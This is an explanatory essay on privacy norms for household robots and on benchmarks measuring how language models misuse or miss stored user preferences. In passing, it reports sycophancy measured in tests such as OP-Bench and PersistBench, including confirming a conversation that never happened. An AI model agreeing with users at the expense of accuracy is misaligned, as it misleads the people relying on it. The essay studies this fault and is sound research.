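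The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in a 2004 article and then in *Privacy in Context* (2010). According to the theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context. A patient who gives a doctor medical records in confidence doesn't lose privacy, but the doctor would break a norm by passing them to the patient's boss.

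Five parameters describe a flow:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the condition under which it passes from one to the other, such as confidentiality or the subject's consent

### One flow, changed five ways

Suppose the teenager in the example household has to be home by eleven. At breakfast the mother asks the robot when the teenager came in, and it tells her 12:40 a.m. The teenager knows the robot answers this question. Many families would accept the robot's answering, but changing one parameter can change their judgment.

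| Parameter | Original flow | Change | Likely judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Robot | Grandmother, who was awake | Easier to accept, since she can decide whether the lateness is worth mentioning |
| Recipient | Mother | The teenager's school | Unacceptable, since the curfew is the family's business |
| Subject | Teenager | Father | Unacceptable, since he has no curfew and his wife would be using the robot to watch him |
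| Type of information | Time of arrival | What the teenager said to a friend at the gate | Unacceptable, since the parents don't need it to enforce a curfew |
| Condition | The teenager knows that the robot answers | The robot reports in secret | Much harder to accept, even for some parents |

Different circumstances can also justify telling the parents more. If the teenager still isn't home at three and isn't answering the phone, the robot should wake the parents without waiting to be asked.

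The theory helps a designer specify a flow of information, but people have to judge whether that flow is appropriate, and families differ. In some homes everyone mentions who came in and when, while in others an older teenager's evenings are private. Nissenbaum also asks people to judge new flows by how well they serve the aims and values of their context. A parent who used to wait up occasionally might find that an exact log of every night damages trust more than it protects the teenager.

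The five parameters leave out part of what people mean by privacy. For *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 American households to help design a home robot. One woman said it would feel odd just to have the robot in the same space when she wants to be alone with a film. That would bother her even if the robot sent no information to anyone, so rules about where a robot may go can't be based only on information flows.

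### Which flows Americans accept

In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) based a survey on the five parameters. They listed eight household devices as senders, eight recipients, nine types of information and twelve conditions, and included flows with no condition. The subject was always the device's owner. After they dropped combinations that made no sense, such as a fridge reporting its owner's heart rate, 3,840 flows remained.

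Each respondent saw one device and one type of information, such as a sleep monitor recording audio, and rated about 80 flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The researchers recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 1,731 who passed an attention check. About 37 people rated each flow. The whole survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

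The table gives average ratings for five of the conditions. Each range runs from the least accepted recipient to the most accepted one.

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The owner has consented | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
| The recipient uses the information for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

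Consent was the only condition that produced a positive average for every recipient, including government intelligence agencies. Without any condition, only "other devices in the home" had a positive average. Even the owner's immediate family did not, so these respondents didn't assume that a device may report on its owner to relatives.

The device and the type of information made less difference, with averages between −0.87 and −0.23. The study's design may have hidden some of the effect, since each respondent saw only one pairing of device and information and had nothing to compare it with. Respondents were somewhat more tolerant when the information suited the device's purpose. They rated a fridge that sends its owner's eating habits at −0.35, and other devices that send the same information at −0.53 or lower. The makers of a robot that cooks, cleans and carries laundry could call almost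 any information relevant to its purpose, so they can't rely on this pattern much.

Apthorpe and colleagues published almost nothing about how far opinions differed. An average of zero could mean everyone was neutral, or that half the respondents approved strongly and half objected strongly. The written comments suggest a wide range. One person called sending information completely unacceptable in any situation, while another thought volunteering data was the way society should move. The paper also cites a Pew survey about a thermostat that learns people's movements around the house and might lower their energy bill. 55% found this unacceptable and 27% acceptable.

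### From a survey to a default

A robot maker could use the same method to set its privacy defaults. It would list every information flow the robot creates and survey people similar to its customers about them. It could then allow the flows that nearly everyone accepts, block those that most people reject, and have the robot ask about the rest. With defaults based on the 2018 results, the robot might share readings with other devices in the house and call for help in an emergency. It would never use what it records for advertising and would ask before sending anything else out of the home.

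An average above zero is too low a bar for allowing a flow, though. The robot can tell the mother tomorrow what it withheld today, but it can't make her forget what it has told her. If wrongly revealing something is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, then by the same reasoning as for overriding a default, the robot should reveal it only if the subject is more than 90% likely to accept this. To apply that test, a maker needs to know what share of people accept each flow, which an average doesn't show.

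The survey also doesn't show what the robot should tell a parent about a teenager, because it covered only information about the device's owner. The researchers suggest follow-up surveys about the owner's child, spouse, roommate or guest. Data on older people's views is limited too, since only 2% to 3% of respondents were 65 or over.

Asking a language model would be even cheaper than asking 1,731 people. In *LLM-CI* (2024), Shvartzshnaider and two other researchers asked language models about smart-home flows of this kind. Because rewording a question could change a model's answer, they counted only answers that stayed the same across several wordings. Even a stable answer is only a guess at what people accept, and models' answers often give little weight to privacy.

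### What parents and children let a robot reveal

Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, asked families to negotiate what a robot may share and with whom. At workshops in an Indiana science museum, parents and children first separately answered questions about Haru, a tabletop robot made by Honda. The questions included whether Haru may tell a girl's parents that she ate an extra cookie, or tell a boy's teacher which maths problems he got wrong. Each parent and child then had to agree on an answer. The researchers analysed six families with children aged seven or older.

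Children said yes significantly more often than their parents. Before they talked, parent and child agreed on only about half of the 36 questions. The answers they then gave together differed significantly from the children's original answers but not from the parents'. Parents prevailed most clearly in the bedroom scenarios, where the shared answer matched the parent's 64% of the time and the child's 20%. On homework, it matched the parent's 38% of the time and the child's 44%.

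When parents in these families overrode their children's privacy preferences, they usually wanted the robot to know and reveal less. One girl thought it was fine for the robot to report the extra cookie. Her mother disagreed, saying "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you" and that she wanted to hear the truth from her daughter. Another mother called it the child's own business. No family would let the robot tell a toy company what a child wished for.

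Some families also found a yes-or-no choice too crude. One boy made a rule that when he said yes and his mother said no, they would stamp the middle of the page. Another boy and his mother accepted a robot that could smell an old banana in his room, but not one that would bother him about dirty underwear. They couldn't set that preference with a switch that only allows or forbids a sensor.

Six families who chose to attend a robot workshop can't represent families in general, and an extra cookie is a less serious matter than a teenager staying out past midnight. In *Snitches Get Unplugged* (2024), Levinson and other colleagues found that adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots depend on the relationships involved. A teenager might not mind if a robot told a sister about a party but object strongly if it told a parent.

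The mother's reason for refusing the cookie report suggests a better way to handle the late arrival. If the parents have set a curfew rule, the robot could remind the teenager that it will answer if the parents ask, and give the teenager time to tell them first. The parents would still find out, and the teenager would have a chance to be honest.

### Older people who don't know who receives their data

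People can judge an information flow only if they know where the information goes. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* with five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York. During the COVID-19 pandemic, each had an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, at home for at least five weeks. The researchers then interviewed them using cards that stated who receives which information and under what conditions. Participants sorted these flows into appropriate and inappropriate.

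All five would let the device send answers to a health questionnaire to the doctor who requested them, and none would let those answers go to Amazon staff. Some opinions changed once the flows were specific. An 85-year-old woman first said she didn't care what anyone found out about her, then rejected nearly every flow on the cards. For instance, she didn't want her doctor to know her interests, because she might be on a dating site.

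None of the participants connected Amazon's employees with developing or monitoring Alexa, the voice assistant on the device. Most thought of Amazon as a company that delivers parcels. A 62-year-old woman said she probably trusted Alexa more than a lot of people, and she felt comfortable asking it questions because it didn't judge her the way her family did. But by default, Amazon saved requests to the account linked to the device, and anyone with the password could play them back. In a shared home, a grandmother might confide in the speaker without realizing that her son can listen to the recordings.

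Cuadra and colleagues treat the assistant as a medium, like a telephone, and the company behind it as the recipient. Apthorpe and colleagues treat the device as the sender. Both descriptions are useful for a robot, because it can decide on its own to tell the mother something and also send a recording to its maker. A family that thinks only about what the robot says aloud will overlook what it sends to the company.

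The participants found the sorting tiring, although it covered a small fraction of the possible flows. One said, "this is worse than going to school." The researchers conclude that giving people full control over each flow is impractical and that interfaces should respect users' expectations by default. A study of five people can't show how common these misunderstandings are, but it does show how someone can accept a device without understanding what they have agreed to.

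### Learning a home's rules means watching it

A robot has to observe a home to learn most of its rules, and it can pick up private information as it does. It has to know when the grandmother is asleep to work out that a ban on vacuuming at two is about her naps. It has to watch guests at the door to learn that they take off their shoes, and it may overhear one of them talking about a divorce. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, consider social robots a greater privacy and security threat than ordinary smart-home devices, partly because they collect so much data and can act on their surroundings.

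A dinner guest hasn't agreed to the household's rules about recording. European data-protection law exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so a family often doesn't need formal consent to record a guest at home. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the recordings. But a guest who learns that the family's robot kept a video of her crying in the kitchen probably won't care whether the family or the company is legally responsible.

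About half of the households in the study by Li and colleagues wanted to restrict how guests interact with a robot, and several proposed a "guest mode". In the version the researchers recommend, visitors can't see the household's data or give the robot tasks without permission. This protects the household from guests, but the robot can still record them. Some participants worried about collecting guests' data and suggested unplugging the robot or asking guests first. One couple in their sixties would explain what the robot can do and bring it out only if their guests wanted to see it. The researchers didn't interview any guests.

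The robot rarely needs to know who a guest is. To learn the rule about shoes, it can record that four of the last five visitors took theirs off, and delete the images at once. If a guest tells it about her nut allergy, she presumably wants it to remember during dinner. It should ask her before keeping that information for her next visit.

### What the remedies cost in learning

The households in Li and colleagues' study suggested many ways to limit what a robot knows. The study didn't measure how well a robot could still learn under those limits, so the drawbacks in this table are reasoned estimates.

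| Remedy | Whom or what it guards against | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Processing and storing data only in the home | The maker and anyone who breaks into its servers | The maker's larger models and, without some sharing, evidence from other homes |
| Deleting observations after a few weeks | Later leaks and prying | Evidence about things that happen rarely |
| Keeping a separate memory for each person | Other members of the household | Freedom to act on everything it knows |
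| Showing when it is recording | Observation that people don't notice | Whatever people do after they switch it off |

**Local processing.** Most participants preferred to keep their data at home or on a server the maker couldn't read. Partial pooling needs evidence from many homes, but not video from any. A robot could report only that this family's vacuuming stops at nine, and the maker could combine that with reports from other homes. Amazon's Astro home robot sends mapping data to the cloud, though Amazon says the data contains no images or video. A map still shows how many rooms people have. Local storage also doesn't protect a teenager's privacy from a father who can open the files.

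A robot that deletes its observations after 30 days will never have two visits to compare if relatives stay every three months. It can still keep a rule the family has confirmed after deleting the observations that led to it. People may not give a maker much credit for deleting data. In the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, a promise not to store information changed ratings significantly in fewer than 10% of comparisons, while consent did so in at least 85%. But the survey used a strict statistical threshold, so it could have missed small improvements.

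A majority of participants wanted personal profiles that other household members couldn't open, and one said these would help keep the peace. But a robot needs a face, a voice or some other identifier to tell people apart, so separate profiles require more personal data. The robot also has to detect who else is in the room before it speaks. About half of the households considered this, and some suggested that the robot announce only that it has a message and send the content to the person's phone.

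A robot's behavior can reveal information even when the robot is barred from sharing it. Suppose a teenager has skipped school and is asleep upstairs at noon, and the robot leaves the landing unvacuumed. The teenager's mother may guess why. To keep the secret, the robot would have to vacuum as usual and wake the teenager, deliberately personalizing its behavior less than it could.

Nearly all households wanted physical controls, such as a lens cover or an off button, because many participants didn't trust assurances that a device wasn't listening. The resulting gaps in the robot's evidence won't be random. People are likely to cover the lens during arguments, which are some of the best evidence of what they demand of each other. A robot that records only calm evenings could wrongly infer that the household doesn't care how chores are divided.

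Using less detailed sensors might often be the easiest way to protect privacy. Li and colleagues recommend using sensors such as motion detectors for routine work and turning on cameras only when someone asks. To keep quiet near a bedroom, for example, a robot only has to detect that somebody is asleep there.

### Remote human operators

With a remotely operated robot, information also reaches someone the household may never meet. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, owners of 1X's NEO can book a remote expert, an employee in California who sees and hears through the robot while controlling it. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), Mielnik still expected operators to control NEO at first. An October report by Компьютерра (2026), *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры*, likewise describes an operator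 in a virtual-reality headset.

The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X lets owners decide when an operator may take over, mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. The company's chief executive acknowledged that a security breach is always possible and said that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data. In published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that customers can opt out of helping to improve the robot.

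Tau Robotics gives its customers less choice. Its robots film the rooms and what the occupants do, and customers can't turn off the filming during a cleaning, according to SecurityLab (2026), *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире*. The company uses the cleanings to train its models.

One defence of remote operators is that families have long let human cleaners into their homes. A cleaner also sees unpaid bills and unmade beds, and most people rely on the cleaner's discretion. But the family can meet the cleaner, and the cleaner doesn't record video. A robot company could come closer to this by assigning each home a regular operator, showing the family who it is, and deleting each session's video afterwards unless everyone in the video has agreed to its use.

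When operators change from week to week, the company has to write down the family's rules for each new one, so a note such as "quiet from two to three, grandmother asleep" ends up in its files. As with the "quiet week" rule, the note should leave out the reason. Blurring can also cause mistakes, since an operator who sees only a blurred figure on the sofa may not notice that the person is asleep.

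The controls that 1X describes also belong to the owner, but the teenager, the grandmother and any guest are on camera too. At a minimum, the robot should announce when a person has taken control of it, and anyone present should be able to send it out of the room.

### Should a robot share nothing until someone agrees?

A restrictive default would have the robot collect and share only what its current task needs until someone explicitly agrees to more. The survey supports this, since people disliked most flows of information out of the home unless the owner had consented. The interviews with older people also support it. Those who understand a device least are probably the least likely to change its settings, so the default has to be safe for them. A restrictive default also works as a penalty default, prompting families that want more personal service to say so. Collecting or sharing too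 little is also easier to correct than a disclosure.

The main argument against it is that consent is often a poor safeguard. One of the survey's respondents said that customers can "consent" by ticking a box for a policy they haven't read. A robot that asks about every flow of information will wear people down until they agree to everything. A man in Li and colleagues' study said that having to tell a robot repeatedly what not to collect would be "a little too much". But if the robot isn't allowed to notice when the grandmother is napping, it will keep waking her.

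Contextual integrity gives a further reason for doubt, because many acceptable information flows involve no consent. Nobody asks the teenager's permission before telling the father that the teenager is upstairs. For emergencies, survey respondents on average accepted flows to every recipient they rated except intelligence agencies, without any mention of consent.

These objections apply more to constant questions than to a restrictive default. A maker could avoid most of the questions by limiting what the robot shares more tightly than what it senses. The robot could then observe what it needs for its work and store that information briefly inside the home. It would need explicit consent to send anything outside, or to tell one household member something about another that the first wouldn't ordinarily learn. That consent should come from the person the information is about, and silence should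 count as refusal. Parents could decide for a child, but the child should know what they decided. Emergencies would be an exception, which everyone in the household would know about in advance.

Makers would get less training data, which is a drawback if 1X's chief executive is right. They could make up some of it by paying volunteer households, as long as everyone who lives there agrees. Guests would still need protection in those homes, and the simplest rule is for the robot to keep nothing about them after they leave unless they ask it to.

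## What tests show about the two errors

A robot can have sensible defaults and an accurate record of a household's rules and still act on the wrong one. In 2026 several research groups measured how often language models do this, and whether they wrongly favor the defaults or the household's rules. Nearly all tested chat assistants on questions from invented users, so the results only partly apply to home robots.

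### Robot planners that keep to their defaults

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten vision-language models, of the kind used as planners for robots, on 8,707 household scenes in which people's values conflict. Each scene has an image from the robot's viewpoint, a description of its task and about seven possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop the floor before anyone slips or try to comfort her.

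Language models wrote the scenes based on details of survey respondents in 64 countries, then wrote how each person in the scene might react to each action. Another model used those reactions to infer which value each action served, such as privacy or efficiency.

When Han and colleagues asked for the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy. That default would be a poor fit for the teenager in the example household.

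The researchers then named a value and told the models to put it first. When the value matched a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with the default, the model did so only 13% to 25% of the time, which is close to the roughly 20% expected from random choice. A model that ignored the instruction entirely would have scored close to zero on the conflicting cases, so the models did sometimes depart from their defaults.

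Some of these failures occurred because the model did not recognise which action served which value. But even when a model identified this correctly, it chose a suitable action in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases.

Fine-tuning one model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on part of the dataset raised its score on conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. The test scenes came from the same pipeline as the training scenes, so part of what the model learned may be the pipeline's phrasing. On a separate set of everyday questions with different value labels, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%.

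Most of the ten models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while the leading models are far larger. "Put privacy first" is also vaguer than "stay out of the teenager's room". The test shows that small planners are bad at following an abstract value when it conflicts with their default behavior, but they might do better with a plainly worded house rule.

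Robots also have trouble with plain household facts, such as who owns what. *PersONAL* (2025) describes a test in which simulated robots search more than 30 photorealistic homes for objects, given a description of which object belongs to whom. The best available systems did much worse than people. A robot with this weakness would bring the grandmother someone else's mug.

### Why a memory may not help

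*Why Bother Me Again?* introduces MemPABench, a test of whether an assistant can learn how someone wants it to work. It covers 14 preferences, including how much the assistant explains, whether it checks before acting and whether it gets in touch unprompted. The researchers simulated four users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed. Each user had one set of preferences for work and another for personal life.

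Each user went through 99 sessions covering four fictional months. Users showed their preferences by reacting when the assistant did something they disliked, rather than by stating rules. On five occasions, a bad experience changed what they wanted. The table gives averages over four language models. Picking settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time.

| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right at work and at home, where the two differ | Right before and after a change |
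|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search of past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| One text file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| None, but told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Message search, Mem0 and MemOS all look for stored text that resembles the user's latest message, and none of them did noticeably better than having no memory. A request about a meeting retrieves earlier meetings but misses the user's complaint about how the assistant handled them. In one case, the message search found an unprompted reminder but not the user's objection to it. Across a sample of tests, the text these three systems retrieved contained a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the text file, which the model reads in full.

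A home robot could fail in the same way. If it searches its memory for "vacuum the hallway", it may find records of times it vacuumed the hallway but not the father's remark that Grandma was asleep. Looking rules up by room, hour and person would be safer than looking them up by similar wording.

The text file made the assistant better at keeping up with changes, partly by making it worse at keeping work and home preferences separate. One user had asked, in a personal session, to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this under a general heading, and three of the four models then dealt with one task at a time at work too, in every repeat, although the user wanted something else there.

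Even when models were told the right setting, they didn't always follow it. Five settings were especially hard to follow, including keeping replies short, hiding the reasoning and offering few alternatives. When told the right choices, the models selected these settings correctly 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed them. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons for its choice of day.

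*Know It, Act on It* (2026) reports a similar gap across 16 systems and 1,000 preferences. The systems often answered questions about a user's preferences accurately but then failed to act on them. The most common fault was misunderstanding the preference, not failing to find it. This may differ from the MemPABench result because MemPABench's preferences concern the assistant's manner, which a search by topic is likely to miss. Whichever fault is more common, a family can't test a robot by asking it to recite the house rules, because it might recite them perfectly and still break them.

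### Personal details where they don't belong

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured over-personalizing with 1,700 questions, based on long conversation histories from 20 people. They looked for three faults:

- **Irrelevance** is bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for. A user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between two web protocols, and the answer mentions recipes.
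- **Sycophancy** is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by confirming a conversation that never took place.
- **Repetition** is giving nearly the same answer to different questions because each one brings up the same stored interest.

One test compared six language models without any memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by between 26% and 61%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 70.6 out of 100 without memory, 52.1 with a simple search of past conversations, and 33.1 with a more elaborate system that summarises information about the user. The more elaborate systems generally did worse.

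A model without memory has few personal details to misuse, so adding memory was bound to lower scores somewhat, but the drop was strikingly large. On questions unrelated to anything the user cared about, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 without memory and 38 with the worst memory system.

Jiang and colleagues test personalized assistants for a similar list of faults, but also for bringing up private details in the wrong setting. That fault matters more in a shared home than in a private chat, because somebody else may be listening.

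*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a test called RPEval. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. The person or model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it for some of the suggestions or let it determine the answer. When ignoring the preference was right, people ignored it 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the models' instructions were to judge whether each preference applied.

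Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. These four figures support that only weakly, since Qwen2.5-7B is the smallest model and did worst. The pattern is clearer when the user has several irrelevant preferences at once. GPT-5 judged 26% of them correctly, compared with 45% to 57% for the other three models. But four models are too few to establish a trend.

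### What might cause over-personalizing

One cause is that memory systems almost always return something. Hu and colleagues found that these systems retrieved a substantial number of entries even when a question had no connection to anything stored. Stricter matching would remove some of these entries, but not those that look highly relevant because the question resembles a user's interests without being about them.

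The model may also give the retrieved text too much weight. Language models use "attention" scores to determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. In Hu and colleagues' tests, retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. This is consistent with the errors but doesn't prove that attention causes them.

Feng and colleagues point to language models' tendency to repeat words and styles from their input. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant memories made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and the answer shifted towards a party. A home robot's planner also reads its notes as text, so a line about the family's film nights could affect how it prepares the living room for a sick guest.

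Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is a possible intention, q is the request and m is the memory. The first term on the right is how likely a user with that intention would be to phrase the request this way. The second is how plausible the intention is, given what the assistant knows about the user.

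Suppose the father, who likes the house cool, tells the robot to make the living room comfortable for Grandma. If he wanted his usual 20°C, he would probably have asked for the heating to go on, so his wording is evidence against using his preference. RP-Reasoner has a language model write the request a person would have made with each possible intention. It ranks the intentions by how closely the written requests match the actual one, ranks them again by plausibility, and picks the intention with the best combined rank.

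On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, this raised the share of preferences the assistant handled correctly from 55% to 83%. On RPEval, with several preferences at once, it reached only 52%, up from 40%.

### How one system makes both errors

A stored rule affects what a robot does only if the memory system finds it and the planner decides that it applies. A system can be bad at both steps, missing rules it needs and misusing the ones it finds.

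*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in 18 models. In 200 cases, the model had to answer a question about one part of the user's life without using a memory from another. In 100 cases, it had to use a stored memory. The table gives failure rates for five of the models.

| Model | Let an irrelevant memory affect the answer | Missed some or all of a useful memory |
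|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 59% |

Models with fewer errors of one kind tended slightly to have more of the other (a correlation of −0.38, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). Differences in how eagerly models use memory could explain this tendency, but not why Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both counts and Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both.

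Across all 18 models, the median failure rate for irrelevant memories was 53%. In a further 200 cases that tested sycophancy, the median failure rate was above 97%. A sycophantic robot might store the father's belief that his mother is steady on her feet, and then agree that she can manage the stairs alone.

These rates don't measure how often assistants fail in daily use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail. For irrelevant memories and sycophancy, they also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed.

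### Why one setting can't fix both

A maker might offer families a slider for how personal the robot should be. Suppose d is the share of occasions on which the robot applies a remembered rule, whatever the situation, and s is the share on which the rule really fits. Then

under-personalizing = s × (1 − d)

over-personalizing = (1 − s) × d

Suppose the family's nine o'clock limit on vacuuming fits on 80% of evenings, because the grandmother is away on the rest.

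| Slider (d) | Evenings with under-personalizing | Evenings with over-personalizing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Moving the slider reduces one error but increases the other, and no position gets the total below 20%. Counting one error as worse than the other can change which end of the slider is better, but it doesn't make the middle better than both ends. A robot that checked whether the grandmother was home could avoid both errors.

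Real systems have a version of this slider, a threshold for how closely a memory must match the question before the model receives it. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised this threshold from 0% to 60% similarity, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, changed how a model's memories were arranged rather than how many it was given. They sorted the memories under headings such as health, finance and schedule, and let a language model add headings where needed. On PersistBench, this cut failures from irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Sycophancy barely changed, and about half of the cases with irrelevant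 memories still failed.

Sorting works badly when a memory belongs under several headings. "No vacuuming while Grandma is asleep", for example, is about chores, the schedule and Grandma's health. Headings for rooms and people might suit a home better, though nobody has tested them in this way.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested ten models on formal letters, such as a message to a tax official from a user who likes jokes and bold type. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences that suited the letter and 86% of those that didn't. Mistral 7B applied 50% and 38%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. These two models fit that pattern, but GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences and only 41% of the unsuitable ones, so models also differ in how well they tell the two apart.

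An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse from 86% to 13%, while its proper use fell only from 89% to 85%. Letting models reason before answering was less useful. In two model families, it increased both proper use and misuse.

Formal letters are easy cases, because almost everyone agrees that jokes don't belong in a letter to a tax official. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested more recent models on harder cases. It used 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same but the preference fits only one of the two. A model's score was how often it used the preference where it fit, minus how often it used it where it didn't. A model that used preferences equally often in both kinds of situation would score zero, no matter how often it used them.

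Seven of the eight models scored between 51 and 65 points when they chose from four ready-made replies. When they wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and got both situations right in only 4% to 18%. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it was given a list of replies. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

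A stricter instruction reduced misuse when the models picked from a list, but they still tended to use the preference in both situations when they wrote their own replies. Households are probably closer to these cases than to letters to tax officials, because nobody tells the robot that a rule is off for the evening and it has to infer this from a cue such as an empty bed.

### What people prefer when the memories are their own

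In most of these tests, researchers or language models decided what counted as too personal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports what 87 people thought of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Each person compared two answers from the same model, only one of which used their personal details. The researchers varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use those details.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
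|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory sparingly | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The figures show that people can dislike personalization even when the details are accurate. The researchers picked pairs in which memory had substantially changed the answer, so the figures aren't evidence that memory is useless in everyday questions.

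Automatic judges chose the answer with memory more often than people did. Where people had a clear preference, they chose it 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 acting as a judge and 81% for a standard reward model, which scores answers to train other models. A maker that tuned its robot with such a judge would push it towards over-personalizing.

The researchers therefore trained their own predictor on people's choices:

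p = σ(b + w·x)

Here p is the probability that someone prefers the answer with memory. The list x compares the two answers on about a dozen features, such as length and whether each assumes too much about the user. The weights w and the constant b come from the data, and σ converts the total into a probability. The predictor correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for the best automatic judge. When ten people repeated some of their judgments three days later, they stuck to 74% of their strong preferences, so the predictor may have little room for improvement.

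Headings and length had the heaviest weights in the predictor, but neither applies to a physical task such as carrying laundry. With only the memory features, the predictor was right 62.5% of the time. A robot maker could copy the method but would have to collect people's judgments of actions.

### From chat assistants to robots

Many of the models tested are already old, and only a few tests include models from the second half of 2026.

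| Test | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 2024–2025 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, three Qwen3 models | 2024–2025 |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 18 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | 2024–2025 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Ten models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.2 | 2024–2025 |
| Hannoon and colleagues | Seven models, from Llama 3.3 70B to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2024–2026 |
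| Han and colleagues | Ten mostly small vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-2B | 2025–2026 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 | 2025–2026 |
| *Why Bother Me Again?* | GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 |
| Lu and colleagues | Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 2026 |

The exact percentages from the older tests probably no longer hold, but the last two tests in the table found both errors in much newer models.

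A robot whose planner is a language model that reads stored notes can fail to find a note, or follow one that doesn't apply, probably for the same reasons as a chat assistant. It may do worse, because most household rules are about actions rather than tone. In MemPABench, the assistants chose the right tone and style 57% to 69% of the time, depending on the memory, but got preferences about how to ask for information and handle several topics right only 34% to 44% of the time.

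An assistant that mentions hiking in every answer is tiresome, but a robot that puts the bread in the fridge every day is doing its job, so the objection to repetition doesn't carry over to robots. A robot's mistakes can also have worse consequences. A reader can skip an irrelevant sentence about recipes, but a robot that wrongly applies a rule about the front door may leave someone standing outside.

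*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that adaptive behaviour that seems helpful on a screen can become more persuasive and carry more authority when a physically present robot does it. The studies it reviews have mixed results, and some found no difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker or an on-screen version. If the argument is right, a grandmother might find it harder to contradict a robot that brings her the wrong tea than an app that suggests it.

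The chat tests also have one user and one right answer per question. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked people which actions they would want from a robot and found that their answers varied widely, though knowing a person's traits helped predict their choice. In a shared home, the same action can be over-personalizing for one member and under-personalizing for another. If the robot keeps the living room at 20°C because the father likes it, he would call that a success, but the grandmother would say it had learned the wrong person's rule.

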